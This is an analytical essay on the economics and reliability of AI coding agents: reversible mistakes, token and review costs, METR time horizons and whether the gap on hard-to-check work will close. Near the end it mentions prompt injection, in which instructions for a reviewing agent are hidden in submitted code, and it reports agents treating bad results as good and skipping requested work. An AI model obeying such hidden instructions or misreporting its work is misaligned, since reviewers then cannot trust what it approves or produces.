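Making the agent much better at the task hardly helps if the risk of damage stays the same. A check that stops nine out of ten destructive commands before they run would cut that risk to a tenth, which helps a great deal even if the agent gets no better at its work. The check could be a person's approval, which need not take much time if destructive commands are rare. Denying the agent the password to the live system is safer still, because it works even when the agent confuses the live system with a copy.

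Benchmarks mostly measure how often agents fail. IBM's ITBench, for example, tests agents on operations work such as diagnosing faults in running systems, but in test environments that evaluators can rebuild. A low score means that an agent often fails, but we can't tell from it how many of those failures would have caused lasting damage to a real company.

Companies can make mistakes reversible again in several ways, all of them limited. One is to keep backups, which reduce how much data is lost permanently. If a company copies its database every night, it can still lose almost a day of orders when the database is deleted in the evening, and restoring the rest takes time. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it, and someone has to have tested that it works.

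Testing on a copy of the live system, often called a staging copy, lets an agent retry without harming the live system. But the change to the live system is still a first attempt, and it can fail on data that the copy lacked.

In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for errors before extending it to everyone. Suppose a service takes a million orders a day and a fault breaks one in 1,000. If 1% of orders go through the new version, about ten will fail on the first day, instead of 1,000. The company can then switch those users back to the old version. With the same 1% share, a fault that breaks one order in 100,000 would appear only about once every ten days, and by then the company may have released the new version to everyone.

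Gradual release also doesn't protect other users from faults that spread beyond the trial group. Users of the old and new versions often share one database, so a command that deletes a table affects all of them immediately. Engineers can reduce this risk by splitting the change into steps. They add the new table, copy the data into it, and switch the program over. They delete the old table last, possibly weeks later, when they have had time to notice mistakes and are confident that nothing still needs it.

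Some actions can't be reliably undone. A company can't take back an email that a customer has read or make leaked passwords secret again, and it may be unable to recover a payment sent to the wrong person. A check on these actions is useful only if it happens before the agent acts.

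## Token costs and the cost of an accepted change

Even when a failed attempt can be undone, the user pays for the agent's tokens and often for a person's time to check the result. Tokens get most of the attention because they appear on an invoice, but checking can cost far more.

### Where the tokens go

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because the harness sends the model the whole conversation again in every round. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 rounds the conversation contains 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 2.6 million. After 100 rounds it has processed about 10 million, so doubling the rounds roughly quadruples the total.

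AI companies reduce the cost of rereading by caching, which means they store the work of processing a prompt and charge much less when the same text comes back. Rereading was still the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), even though each output token costs dozens of times as much as a cached one. The researchers ran eight models from 2025 on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times each. An average task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code.

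Data from companies show the same imbalance. Gergely reports that 90% of the tokens used in Cursor are input tokens. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, the median call to a coding agent sends about 400 times as many tokens as it returns, according to Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*

Sonnet 4.5 spent about 30% of its rounds exploring the code, 34% editing and debugging, and 17% testing the result. The rounds that cost much more than the rounds around them were mostly those that added new text, for instance by opening a file or running the tests. The user then pays for that text again in every later round. If a test run prints 10,000 tokens and the agent works for another 40 rounds, that output adds 400,000 tokens to what the agent reads. Carlini's decision to have tests print only a few lines therefore probably saved money too. But Agarwal and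 colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 7%, because the agent spent extra rounds looking for what was missing.

Agents also use many tokens on tasks they never solve. The eight models that Bai and colleagues tested all failed the same 100 tasks, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 tasks they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), some agents also kept revising solutions that had already passed, even though they could see and run all the tests.

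Running several agents at once adds costs. Each of Carlini's nearly 2,000 sessions began with no memory of the project, so the agent had to learn about it before doing anything useful. He had the agents keep detailed notes to shorten this step. When all 16 agents were fixing the same bug, he was paying 16 times for one fix.

### Why the same task costs different amounts

When a model attempted the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found a typical ratio of about 2.5 over ten runs. On one task, the input ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million tokens with the same request and code. Rereading probably magnifies small differences, since an agent that opens an irrelevant file early carries its contents through the rest of the run.

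Bai and colleagues ranked each set of four runs by cost and found that success rose a little from the cheapest to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A spending limit could still stop some runs that would have succeeded, because an agent may use more tokens when it is already in trouble and then recover. But it is reasonable to stop and inspect a run that has become unusually expensive.

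It's hard to know a task's cost in advance. Among tasks that experts expected to take a person more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself.

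The choice of model can affect token use more than chance differences between runs. In FeatureLoop, Feng and colleagues divided each model's total tokens, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks it completed. GLM 5.3 used about seven times as many tokens per completed task as Grok 4.6, although the two completed nearly the same share of tasks. However, Grok 4.6 broke working features more often, and token counts don't include the harm this does to users.

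### The cost of an accepted change

A team that retries until a change passes its check pays for every failed attempt and for every check. If each attempt has the same chance s of being accepted, the team needs 1/s attempts on average. The cost per accepted change is then

(A + C) / s + wL

where A is the cost of an attempt, C is the cost of checking it, w is the share of accepted changes that are wrong (one minus the precision), and L is the average damage from a wrong one.

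Suppose an attempt costs $2, half the attempts are right, and the check is perfect, so w is zero. With an automatic check that costs one cent, an accepted change costs $2.01 divided by 0.5, or about $4. If an engineer paid $100 an hour instead spends 45 minutes reviewing each attempt, the check costs $75 and an accepted change costs $154. The table shows how three improvements would change these figures.

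| | One-cent automatic check | $75 human review |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $4.02 | $154.00 |
| Token prices fall 13-fold | $0.33 | $150.31 |
| Success rises from 50% to 90% | $2.23 | $85.56 |
| The check costs half as much | $4.01 | $79.00 |

With the automatic check, tokens make up almost the whole cost of an accepted change, so cheaper tokens reduce it most. With human review, tokens are under 3% of the cost. Making them free would save only $4, while making the agent more reliable or the review quicker would save roughly $70.

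A team can also use a cheap check to decide which changes a person reviews. Suppose a one-cent test suite accepts 95% of correct changes and 20% of wrong ones, and a perfect reviewer sees only the changes that pass. About 83% of those are correct, so the reviewer rejects far fewer, and the cost of an accepted change falls from $154 to $95. If the tests accepted only 5% of wrong changes, it would fall to $83. The agent makes more attempts per review, but at $2 each they add little to the cost.

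Skipping the reviewer is cheaper still if mistakes do little damage. If an automatic check accepts all correct work and a tenth of incorrect work, about 9% of the changes it accepts are wrong, and an accepted change costs under $4 before any damage. The $75 review is worth paying for only if a wrong change does more than about $1,650 of damage on average. If the agent is right 90% of the time, that threshold rises to about $7,600. More reliable agents can therefore make review harder to justify for small changes, though review remains worthwhile for something like a payment system.

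The formula underestimates the cost when tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, its average success rate is 50%, for which the formula gives two attempts per task. But the hard tasks need ten attempts each on average, which raises the overall average to 5.6 attempts per task, or $428 per change with human review. A sensible team would give up on the hard tasks sooner and have a person do them.

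### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

The 13-fold fall in the table is roughly one year's decline at the recent rate. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to 13-fold a year. On one of the benchmarks, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science called GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well less than 18 months later for $0.0004 a question.

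Epoch AI's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*), so coding agents may not have become cheaper at the same rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included software engineering benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, which is still very fast.

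Bills have still risen. *The State of AI* (Pardinas, 2026), a report from Jellyfish, found that the median user's monthly cost at a typical company rose from $5 in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026. People move to newer models and give agents longer jobs instead of buying the same performance for less. When a new model arrived at JetBrains during Agarwal's study, engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in the weeks they worked with it.

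A few users cost far more than the median. The average user cost $248 in May, and one in a hundred cost at least $2,452. At least one person's monthly bill that spring exceeded $12,500, which Pardinas gives as the pay of a junior American developer.

### What the heaviest users get for their tokens

Developers who use more tokens merge more work, but not proportionally more. Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) compared token use with merged pull requests for about 7,500 developers in the first quarter of 2026. Tokens per merged pull request were about 7 million for the median developer and 69 million for the top tenth. Jellyfish summarizes the result as nearly ten times the tokens for about twice the output, but the tenfold figure is for tokens per merged pull request, not total tokens. Since the heaviest users also merged more, their total use must have been more than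 ten times as high.

The difference is even larger in dollars. The lowest-spending fifth of developers used about $3 of tokens over the quarter and merged 11 pull requests on average. The highest-spending fifth used $1,822 and merged 23. Jellyfish puts the cost per pull request at $0.28 for the lowest group and $89.32 for the highest.

The $0.28 isn't a realistic price for agent work, because people who spend $3 a quarter on tokens must be writing most of their code by hand. The extra output gives a better estimate. If tokens caused the entire difference in output between the two groups, the 12 extra pull requests cost about $152 each. That is roughly two hours of the junior developer's pay, which would be a good price for a useful change if checking it took little time.

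But this is a correlation, published by a vendor. Developers who merge many pull requests may use more tokens because they have more work to do, and those pull requests may be smaller.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and comparing each engineer's busy and quiet weeks. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits (confidence interval 2% to 25%). Engineers still chose when to use agents, so this doesn't prove cause and effect either, but it suggests that differences between heavy and light users don't fully explain the weak link between tokens and commits.

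Some of the remaining tokens went to work that never becomes a commit. In 89% of the coding agent evaluations in a survey at the company, technical staff said they had used the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as research or planning. Other tokens were wasted, and the token count doesn't distinguish between the two.

Token bills also leave out the time people spend dealing with the results. Of the 299 employees who answered a question about this, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and dealing with it took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. At $100 an hour, that is $160 a week, about twice what Pardinas's median user spends on tokens in a month. The material included documents as well as code, so only part of the $160 counts as the cost of checking changes.

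### The compiler's budget and the browser's

Large projects can still have high token costs even with little human review. The C compiler used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens and cost just under $20,000 in total, or about $10 and a million input tokens per session. Lin reports that the Cursor browser used trillions of tokens, at least 900 times as many as the compiler, for about ten times as much code. He gives no dollar cost, and estimating one would be risky because cached tokens are much cheaper than others. The two companies may also have counted cached tokens differently.

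A browser is a harder project than a compiler, so weaker checking is only one possible reason for the gap. Still, Cursor's agents kept building for long stretches on code that didn't compile, and Lin says some ran "far too long".

Neither figure is a cost per accepted change, since nobody was waiting to accept and use either program. Both figures also leave out people's time, such as Carlini's work on the tests. The $165,000 bill for moving Bun to Rust likewise excludes the cost of building its test suite.

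### When to buy another attempt

A team that has already had several failures should ignore what it has spent and ask what the next attempt is worth. If a right change is worth V, another attempt pays when

paV > A + C + (1 − p)fL

where p is now the chance that the next attempt is right, given the earlier failures, and a and f are the rates at which the check accepts right and wrong work. Suppose the change is worth $500 and p has fallen to 10%. With a perfect one-cent check, the team expects to gain $50 for about $2 and should carry on. With a perfect $75 review, it would spend $77 to gain $50 and should stop. It should also stop if the one-cent check accepts a tenth of wrong work and each wrong change does $1,000 of damage, because the expected damage alone is $90.

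More attempts are therefore worth paying for when checking is cheap, wrong work rarely gets through, and the next attempt has a fair chance of producing a different result. When checking is expensive, it is usually better to get more information from each check. With the $75 reviewer and an agent that is right half the time, comments that raise the agent's chance of success on later attempts from 50% to 80% would cut the cost per accepted change from $154 to $125, not counting the time spent writing them. The comments would be worth writing if each set took less than $46 of the reviewer's time.

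In BOBA-bench, bare failure messages and the repairs that followed added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, depending on the model. Without repairs, the typical chain took 182 to 739 calls. The repairs completed eight more chains in every hundred and, if the models rank in roughly the same order on both measures, increased the number of calls by between a quarter and two fifths. A second full attempt at the chain would double the calls, and the user would still have to work out which attempt had succeeded.

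But somebody has to notice the failures. If a person spent five minutes checking each of the first 19 requests, that would cost about $158 per chain at $100 an hour, which may be more than the extra calls cost. A user who has paid for that check should tell the agent what they saw. Cuadron and Gupta call more attempts "an inefficient substitute for telling the agent what is wrong".

Corrections don't necessarily reduce the token bill. In FeatureLoop, they increased the number of completed tasks but also raised the average number of tokens per completed task by about 18%. Each additional completed task took about twice as many tokens as the average without corrections. Those tokens are well worth paying for if a person would otherwise spend an hour finishing the task, but not if there is little need for it.

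A team that expects many similar changes can also build a better automatic check. Tests that take $4,000 worth of an engineer's time and fully replace the $75 review save about $150 per accepted change, so they pay for themselves after 27 accepted changes. If the tests only screen out most of the bad changes before review, as in the example that brought the cost down to $95, they pay for themselves after 68. For a single unusual feature, having someone read the code would be cheaper.

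## Whether the gap will close

The argument that agents will stay much better at easily checked work rests on three premises: training mostly improves performance on work that a program can score, skill gained that way carries over only partly to other work, and much real software work can't be made easy to check.

Even if all three premises are true, agents could still become good enough at the harder kind of work. Human engineers design features and judge their colleagues' code without an easy, perfect check, so an agent with comparable judgement could too. The second premise therefore matters most.

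### Does training only improve what a program can score?

Some evidence supports the first premise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify the answers. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models attempt without external tools, although there were too few early results to rule one out. A program also scores WeirdML, so automatic scoring may speed up progress only if companies train on that kind of task.

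One objection is that reinforcement learning is only part of training. Models first learn to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), which doesn't require scoring their work. Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that most of a model's taste comes from pretraining, except in fields where companies have trained it heavily with reinforcement learning. He guesses that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If he is right, the gap will widen, but agents' judgement will still improve.

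Another objection is that a task can look impossible to score only because every attempt at it is bad. A researcher tested this by asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment published in 2018. In the experiment, a judge program has to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which two opponents take turns revealing. One opponent argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met.

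GPT-3 lost track of the task almost immediately. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders where the hardest code should have been. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the opponents cooperate. Almost no attempt fully succeeded before GPT-5, but all three of GPT-5.6's attempts did. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, although a count of complete successes alone would have shown a sudden jump.

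In 2023, a company could hardly have trained a model on this task, because all the attempts were too poor for a score to tell them apart. The same 14 requirements became useful once models could write partial solutions. But this was one task, and the researcher could list the requirements because the right answer was already known. A maintainer deciding whether a new feature belongs in a project has no such list. The experiment is better evidence that pass-or-fail grading misses progress than that every task will eventually become easy to score.

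The strictest version of the first premise is hard to defend, because scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply even though only people can grade that work.

### Greenblatt's ranking and forecast

Greenblatt sorts tasks into those the agent can easily check itself, those only a trainer or evaluator can easily check, and those nobody can. If training explained most of the gap, performance should drop most between the second group and the third. He thinks it drops most between the first and the second. This is only his impression, but it suggests that much of the gap depends on what an agent can find out while it works.

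In April, Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. He expects this horizon to grow faster and faster, because an agent that finds and fixes all its mistakes can work on a task of any length.

Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance per hour of work of making a mistake it never recovers from. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then about 69 hours. Cutting the risk to 0.9% adds only about 8 hours, but an equal cut from 0.2% to 0.1% adds about 347. Good tests lower this risk by exposing mistakes while the agent can still fix them.

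Greenblatt expects the horizon at 90% success to be only hours or days. The simple model can't produce such a large gap between the 50% and 90% horizons. If the 50% horizon were two working years, the model would put the 90% horizon at about 15 weeks. His forecast makes more sense if a sizeable minority of tasks contain something that stops the agent early, however well it does on the others.

METR's latest figures allow a rough test of the forecast. The best models now have a horizon of about one working week on METR's tasks. Greenblatt estimated in the spring that horizons on his easily checked tasks were about 20 times as long, which would now mean about five months. He also thought a factor well above 100 was plausible, which would mean two years or more. Moving Bun to Rust replaced an estimated three engineer-years of work, but one success that a company chose to publicise doesn't establish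 a 50% success rate on tasks that long.

### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in terms of how long tasks take humans. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

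GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeded about half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks near that length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third. Retries could help only on the rest.

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences from real work that METR's researchers listed. The agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, rarely has to ration a scarce resource, and can usually recover from a single mistake. Its environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. The tasks therefore have most of the conditions that make retrying easy.

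METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Witkin thinks the result for messy tasks should have been the headline, since no model solved more than 30% of the messier half. That figure is out of date, because the models are from early 2025 or before, but the criticism still applies to anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job an agent can do in a real workplace.

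He also objects to the human times. METR paid people by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and averaged roughly three successful timings per task. On issues from METR's own code, its staff were 5 to 18 times as fast as the people it had hired. Some readers replied that a consistent error would change the horizons but not how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) largely supports them. Uncertainty in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend as well, but this is untested.

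Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters little for comparing today's best models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes.

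### The latest horizons

Forecasts for 2026 turned out to be too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours by March. That estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

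METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* calculated earlier in 2026. That analysis predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing, but the slowdown hadn't arrived by November.

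### Does the skill carry over to messier work?

METR's update also included tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

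This supports the second premise, but the trend is more encouraging. A year earlier, models' test designs were "clearly below the bar", and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Evidently, a design can meet METR's bar without being useful in practice. Similarly, models got steadily better on the 14 requirements long before anyone could use the result. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

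Figures from inside AI companies are closer to everyday work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looks at where agents' performance is still uneven. Even when delegated research tasks take people only two to four hours, agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

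Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show how misleading METR's chart is. He used models' overall benchmark scores to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks at 80% success. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. His figures imply that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success is about 12 minutes. He also thinks the gap is growing. Greenblatt, however, put it at a factor of two or three at 50% success in the spring and saw no sign of rapid growth.

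Some of the difference probably arises because METR timed hired professionals who were new to the code, while OpenAI's researchers presumably know theirs. If people who know the code are 5 to 18 times as fast, a 40-hour METR task might take them two to eight hours. That alone could account for the difference between a working week on METR's tasks and an afternoon at OpenAI.

Horizons at 80% success are also very sensitive to bad requests. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible or hopelessly unclear, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are, it can't reach 80% at any task length. Benchmarks try to remove such tasks, so comparing a benchmark horizon with one measured on delegated work exaggerates the difference in ability. But unclear requests are part of real work, so the lower horizon measured there may better describe what users experience.

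How easy a task is to check doesn't fully explain where agents fail, either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. Yet engineers can often test inference code by comparing its output with that of a slower version. Such code may be hard for other reasons. For instance, it may have to coordinate many machines, and Greenblatt considers code that does this difficult to build in small steps.

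### Making checks cheaper

The third premise is true of much software work today, but teams can make checking easier. They can write fuller tests, which takes less work with agents' help. They can also state a general rule, such as that compressing and then expanding a file should always return the original, and have a program test it on thousands of random inputs. But even a very large test suite can leave gaps, as Bun's roughly 60,000 tests did when they missed all 19 of the known regressions.

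Replaying real use can fill some of the gaps in testing. A team records the requests that reach its live service, sends copies to the old and new versions, and compares the answers. As with Carlini's use of GCC, the old version supplies the expected result, so nobody has to write it. Running Bun's two versions on enough real projects could have exposed the lower limit on file name length, because some projects exceeded it.

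Replay works best when behaviour should stay the same, because with a new feature a different answer may be what the user wanted. The team also has to stop the copied requests from sending emails or charging customers a second time. A recording made in June won't test the program that closes the accounts in December.

Written specifications can turn some of a maintainer's judgement into separate questions. FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. That is too long for one ordinary change, but a project could reuse rules about style or permissions for years. A specification also needs something to enforce it. The agents in AgentSWE had full written requirements and still left out many of the requested features.

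Formal proof offers the strongest enforcement because a proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Writing proofs used to be a major obstacle, but agents wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The remaining difficulty is specifying the right requirement. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. It is much harder to write a specification for a menu that users should find easy to understand.

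All these methods work best when someone can define correct behaviour in advance, or when an older version already shows it, so they make the third premise less true for migrations, repairs and calculations than for new features.

### The case for ending human code review

Model reviewers could in principle cover the rest, because they can read a change without a formal definition of success. In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper with no new experiments, Monperrus (2026) argues that model reviewers should replace mandatory human review for most changes.

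Monperrus's case for having agents review code depends on their doing it better than busy people, not on their being perfect. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time reviewing, and a contributor often waits more than a day for comments. Research at Microsoft found that human reviews seldom catch deep errors. An agent can start immediately, read the full history of the code, run the tests and fix what it finds. Monperrus expects people to approve agents' code after a quick look, because it seems plausible and the tests pass. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that a named person must answer for.

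Chen and Stratton found that approval took 56% longer after firms adopted agents, so he was right about the queue. But reviews also became longer and drew more comments, which suggests that reviewers weren't approving changes automatically.

The evidence on model reviewers is less favorable to Monperrus's argument. He cites work from 2022 and 2023 that found the models' comments comparable to those of trained people. But when Cuadron and Gupta tested much newer models on finished code, the models' verdicts were right only 53% of the time.

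Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. If 80% of the submitted work is right, a single reviewer as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5, the best in that test, would raise that share to about 83% in the work it approves. With five such reviewers, the share would be about 91% in the work that all five approve, if their mistakes were unrelated, but they would also reject a third of the right work. Real reviewers would do worse, because their mistakes overlap. In the study Monperrus co-wrote, 48 programs by coding agents failed together far more often than chance would predict.

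He also concedes that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a reviewing agent in the submitted code. Human reviewers don't have this weakness.

Cuadron and Gupta didn't ask people to judge the same code, so their test doesn't show how much better a human reviewer would have done. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of human fixes that their projects had already merged, so human verdicts are inconsistent too. The results are a good reason not to rely on a model as the only reviewer, but they don't show that every human review is worthwhile.

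### Missing ability, missing feedback or poor tools?

Whether the gap closes also depends on why agents fail when checking is hard. The three common explanations each predict a different result.

| Explanation | What should help most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | A stronger model | The same model succeeds with better feedback or tools |
| The agent lacks feedback | Telling it what is wrong | It still fails after learning exactly what is wrong |
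| Its prompts and tools are poor | Better instructions, memory or tools | Several good harnesses give the same results |

BOBA-bench tested the third explanation most directly. When Cuadron and Gupta changed the harness, the models completed no more chains and often fewer, and they failed largely at the same requests. Poor tools therefore don't seem to explain the failures there. Better memory might still help, since Claude Fable 5 did much better in the earlier runs that kept one conversation.

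Other results suggest that prompting and tools matter more. METR thinks better elicitation (getting a model to use the abilities it has) could fix many of the quality problems that led maintainers to reject agents' changes. The Fermat agents succeeded only after they moved to a platform that helped them coordinate. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 skipped large parts of long tasks, which he could mostly correct with better prompts and a better harness. The main remaining problem was poor judgement, such as treating bad results as good. He partly made up for it by having the agents do far more low-value work. He expects better harnesses to matter most on very large tasks, but to explain only a modest part of the gap between METR's tasks and easily checked ones.

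There is stronger evidence that missing feedback contributes to the gap. In BOBA-bench, agents completed more chains when they were told that verification had failed, even with no further detail. Restarting an agent on the same code without that message didn't help, so the improvement came from the information rather than the extra attempt.

Feedback didn't close the gap, though. When Cuadron and Gupta named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 still left more than half of its failures unfixed. Some of those tests may have been unfair, but the other failures suggest that the model lacked ability. Agents also seemed to lack ability in Greenblatt's attempt to improve a piece of AI research, where they could easily measure their results but had few good ideas to try.

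Stronger models should make fewer mistakes, but they may not cope better with the ones they miss. Cuadron and Gupta found that stronger models generally failed less often when the existing code was verified. When the code contained an unnoticed mistake, every model's failure rate rose by a similar amount.
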